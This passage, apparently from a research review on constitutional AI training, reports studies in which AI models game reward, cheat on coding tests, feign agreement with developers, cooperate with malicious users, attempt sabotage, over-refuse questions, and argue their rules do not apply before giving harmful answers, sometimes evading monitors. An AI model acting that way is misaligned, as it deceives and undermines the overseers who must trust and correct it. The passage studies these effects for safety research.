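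The principles may also have had limited influence on the judge's choices. In a validation test with 50 handwritten examples, the judge picked the intended answer 90% of the time when given the matching principle and 77% of the time when given a principle written for a different question. The researchers attribute the 77% result mostly to principles that apply to many questions.

A developer can have a model write new answers to fit a constitution instead of choosing between existing ones. In *Open Character Training* (2025), a larger model receives the desired character traits as instructions and writes the chosen answers, while the policy being trained writes the rejected ones. The training data omits these instructions, so the policy has to learn the traits from the answers. The method uses DPO with an added imitation loss, which makes it fairly close to ORPO. Its chosen answers should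 show the principles more clearly than those in HH-RLHF, though the policy would also learn the larger model's style.

### Which wording matches human choices?

Kyrychenko and colleagues also tested the wording of principles without training a policy. Llama-3-8B applied 185 principles to 1,800 conversations in which people had already picked an answer. Its choices matched theirs 57.8% of the time on average, not much better than chance.

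Positively worded principles had 27% higher odds of matching the human choice than negatively worded ones. The paper describes them as 27% more likely to match, which would be a larger difference. If a negative principle matched people 55% of the time, 27% higher odds would raise this to about 61%. Principles about what an answer should do also did slightly better than principles about the assistant's character, with 5% higher odds.

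For helpfulness, the best principle was just to choose the better answer, which matched people 68.5% of the time, so detailed principles don't always produce better labels. This part of the study measures whether the judge agrees with people, while the comparison after training measures whether the policy changed. Positive wording can improve the judge's agreement with people even if the trained models did worse on positively worded principles.

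### Do broad principles generalise better than specific ones?

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of constitution in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. One had four principles for each of five traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. The other had nine general principles about what is good for humanity. A pretrained model with 175 billion parameters applied the principles to pairs of answers, and the researchers trained reward models on its preferences.

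In the most controlled comparison, the AI judge labelled the same answers to the same questions under each constitution. The largest reward model trained on the broad principles detected most of the unwanted traits nearly as well as one trained on the specific principles. It did worse on an AI's insistence on having its own identity, where it scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. But it was better at detecting ordinary harmful answers, which neither constitution specifically targeted.

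For the unwanted traits, the broad principles worked well only with the largest reward model. Smaller reward models, with up to 52 billion parameters, did much worse when trained on the same labels. The same could happen when ORPO trains a small model. Even if a capable judge applies a broad principle well, the model being trained may be too small to work out what the labels have in common.

Kundu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with the broad reward model to train a policy. Crowdworkers found it almost as harmless as a policy trained with a constitution aimed at specific harms, and it was less likely to state a desire for power. These results show some generalisation, but the training situations were less broad than the principles because the researchers had generated questions to elicit problematic traits. Several of the nine principles also contrasted humanity's good with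 the AI's own interests.

A broad principle also leaves more to the model's interpretation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that a model fills in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, which may favour some perspectives in ways that are hard to detect before release. Kundu and colleagues recommend using both broad and specific principles, because specific ones give developers more control over particular harms.

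Anthropic's 2026 constitution discusses a similar choice between rules and judgement. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to check but cannot anticipate every situation, while judgement can adapt to new ones. Experiments only partly support this argument that judgement should generalise.

*Beyond Preferences* offers some support for including broad principles. It compared two ten-principle constitutions, using each to train a Mistral-7B model on revised answers and then with DPO. The first constitution came only from people's preferences between answers, while half the principles in the second came from people's general statements about how AI should behave. On 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the model trained with the first constitution made harmful or violent suggestions 37% of the time, compared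 with 11% for the other model. The two models scored almost identically on general knowledge and social bias.

The test was small and the researchers rated these answers themselves, but the explanation is plausible. People judging everyday answers seldom need to mention safety, so principles inferred from their choices mostly concern clarity and style. General statements cover rare but serious situations that the everyday data miss.

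Adding reasons to the rules might also help. Two 2026 studies, *Model Spec Midtraining* and *Teaching Claude Why*, found benefits from explaining the values behind a model's rules. But in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found that the reasons given made little difference. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, on three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one said the rules applied because they were in the constitution, and one justified them by American interests. The training combined written documents, SFT, and GRPO with a Claude model as judge.

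All three models learned to break their rules about equally easily when further training rewarded it. This doesn't show that reasons never help, because each constitution had only one initial training run. National interest is also an indirect reason for avoiding harm, and a reason more closely tied to the rule might have worked better.

### When does reward exploitation spread?

A policy that learns to exploit a reward can also misbehave in ways that no reward encouraged. Researchers call such broad effects of narrow training *emergent misalignment*. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy learns a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator instead of doing the task, then applies it elsewhere.

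*School of Reward Hacks* (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train models on harmless examples of exploitation, such as writing to satisfy a crude scoring rule, and some of the models went on to show unrelated misaligned behaviour. Offline ORPO could have the same effect if the chosen answers contained such exploits.

Anthropic researchers found a stronger effect with reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's production training. The model learned to cheat and also began to feign agreement with its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. Standard safety training on chat prompts improved its behaviour in chats but not in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools to take actions.

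Three measures reduced the wider misbehaviour: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, which is called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to other misbehaviour, perhaps because it no longer meant breaking a rule.

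How a developer gives this permission may matter. According to Khursheed and colleagues, a later study, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), used training documents that described reward exploitation as acceptable, but these did not prevent wider misalignment once the model had learned to exploit rewards.

Khursheed and colleagues' own experiment had a milder outcome. They trained gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. On new coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. Severe emergent misalignment stayed near zero, although the model took harmful actions slightly more often in a separate agentic test.

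The different starting points may explain the contrast with Anthropic's result. Gpt-oss-20b had already been trained extensively as an assistant, while Anthropic started from a pretrained model and taught it about cheating. No experiment has yet isolated this difference.

Training on a constitution beforehand did not stop the coding models from learning to cheat, but it did limit how much the cheating spread to other tasks. On short writing tasks with easily exploited scoring rules, they cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b did after the same reinforcement learning. Adding questions about the constitution to about a quarter of the training did not reduce cheating in code. Some of those questions were about not gaming a metric, but they were single-turn conversations, while the coding tasks required many steps.

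In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems and penalised them for answering the same requests in plain language. The original model's rate of harmful answers to new maths-style requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The models trained on a constitution reached 60% at that point, but caught up after 120 steps. The original model's behaviour on new plain-language requests barely changed.

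Learning a rule may not stop a model from breaking it, but can change how the model justifies doing so. The models trained on a constitution gave 92% of their harmful answers after arguing that the rules did not apply, for example because a makeshift knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this for only 34% of its harmful answers. A monitor could look for such arguments, but after the coding experiment, monitors caught fewer of the constitution-trained models' cheats on one of two tests.

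### What makes behaviour generalise?

Behaviour seems to carry over when a new prompt resembles the training prompts in a way the policy has learned to use. The prompts shared a subject in Yue and Vance's GRPO experiments, and the mathematical wording of a harmful request in Khursheed and colleagues' reinforcement learning. Similar values or intentions were not enough, since models trained to discuss honesty in conversations still cheated in code.

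This limit applies to both good and bad behaviour. Anthropic's chat-based safety training did not carry over to agentic tasks, and the coding exploits that Khursheed and colleagues studied did not lead to severe misalignment in other settings. Anthropic's broader failure shows that the limit doesn't always hold. More varied safety training helped in that case, probably because the model could no longer rely on features found only in chats.

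For a lesson to carry over, the policy must also be able to produce the behaviour on a new prompt. Neither refusing nor writing longer answers requires new facts, so both spread easily under GRPO. Kundu and colleagues' results with reward models and reinforcement learning suggest that larger models can recognise more abstract patterns. The DPO results in *Beyond Preferences* suggest that it is important to include principles for rare situations.

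There is less direct evidence on ORPO. C3AI found gains on new safety tests, whereas Karouzos and colleagues' ORPO model became safer on cybercrime but slightly less safe on violence. The two studies used different models, data and tests, so they don't show which feature of the training caused the different results.

A policy trained with ORPO could also learn a blind spot like the one about former states. Suppose a developer pairs each answer with "I don't know" and has a judge choose between them. If the judge chooses "I don't know" over eleven of twelve right answers about former states, the SFT term will train the policy to refuse those questions, and the odds-ratio penalty will push it away from the right answers. No one has tested whether the refusals would spread to other former states as strongly as they did under GRPO. A developer could find out by changing those twelve labels, training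 again and comparing how often the two policies refuse new questions.
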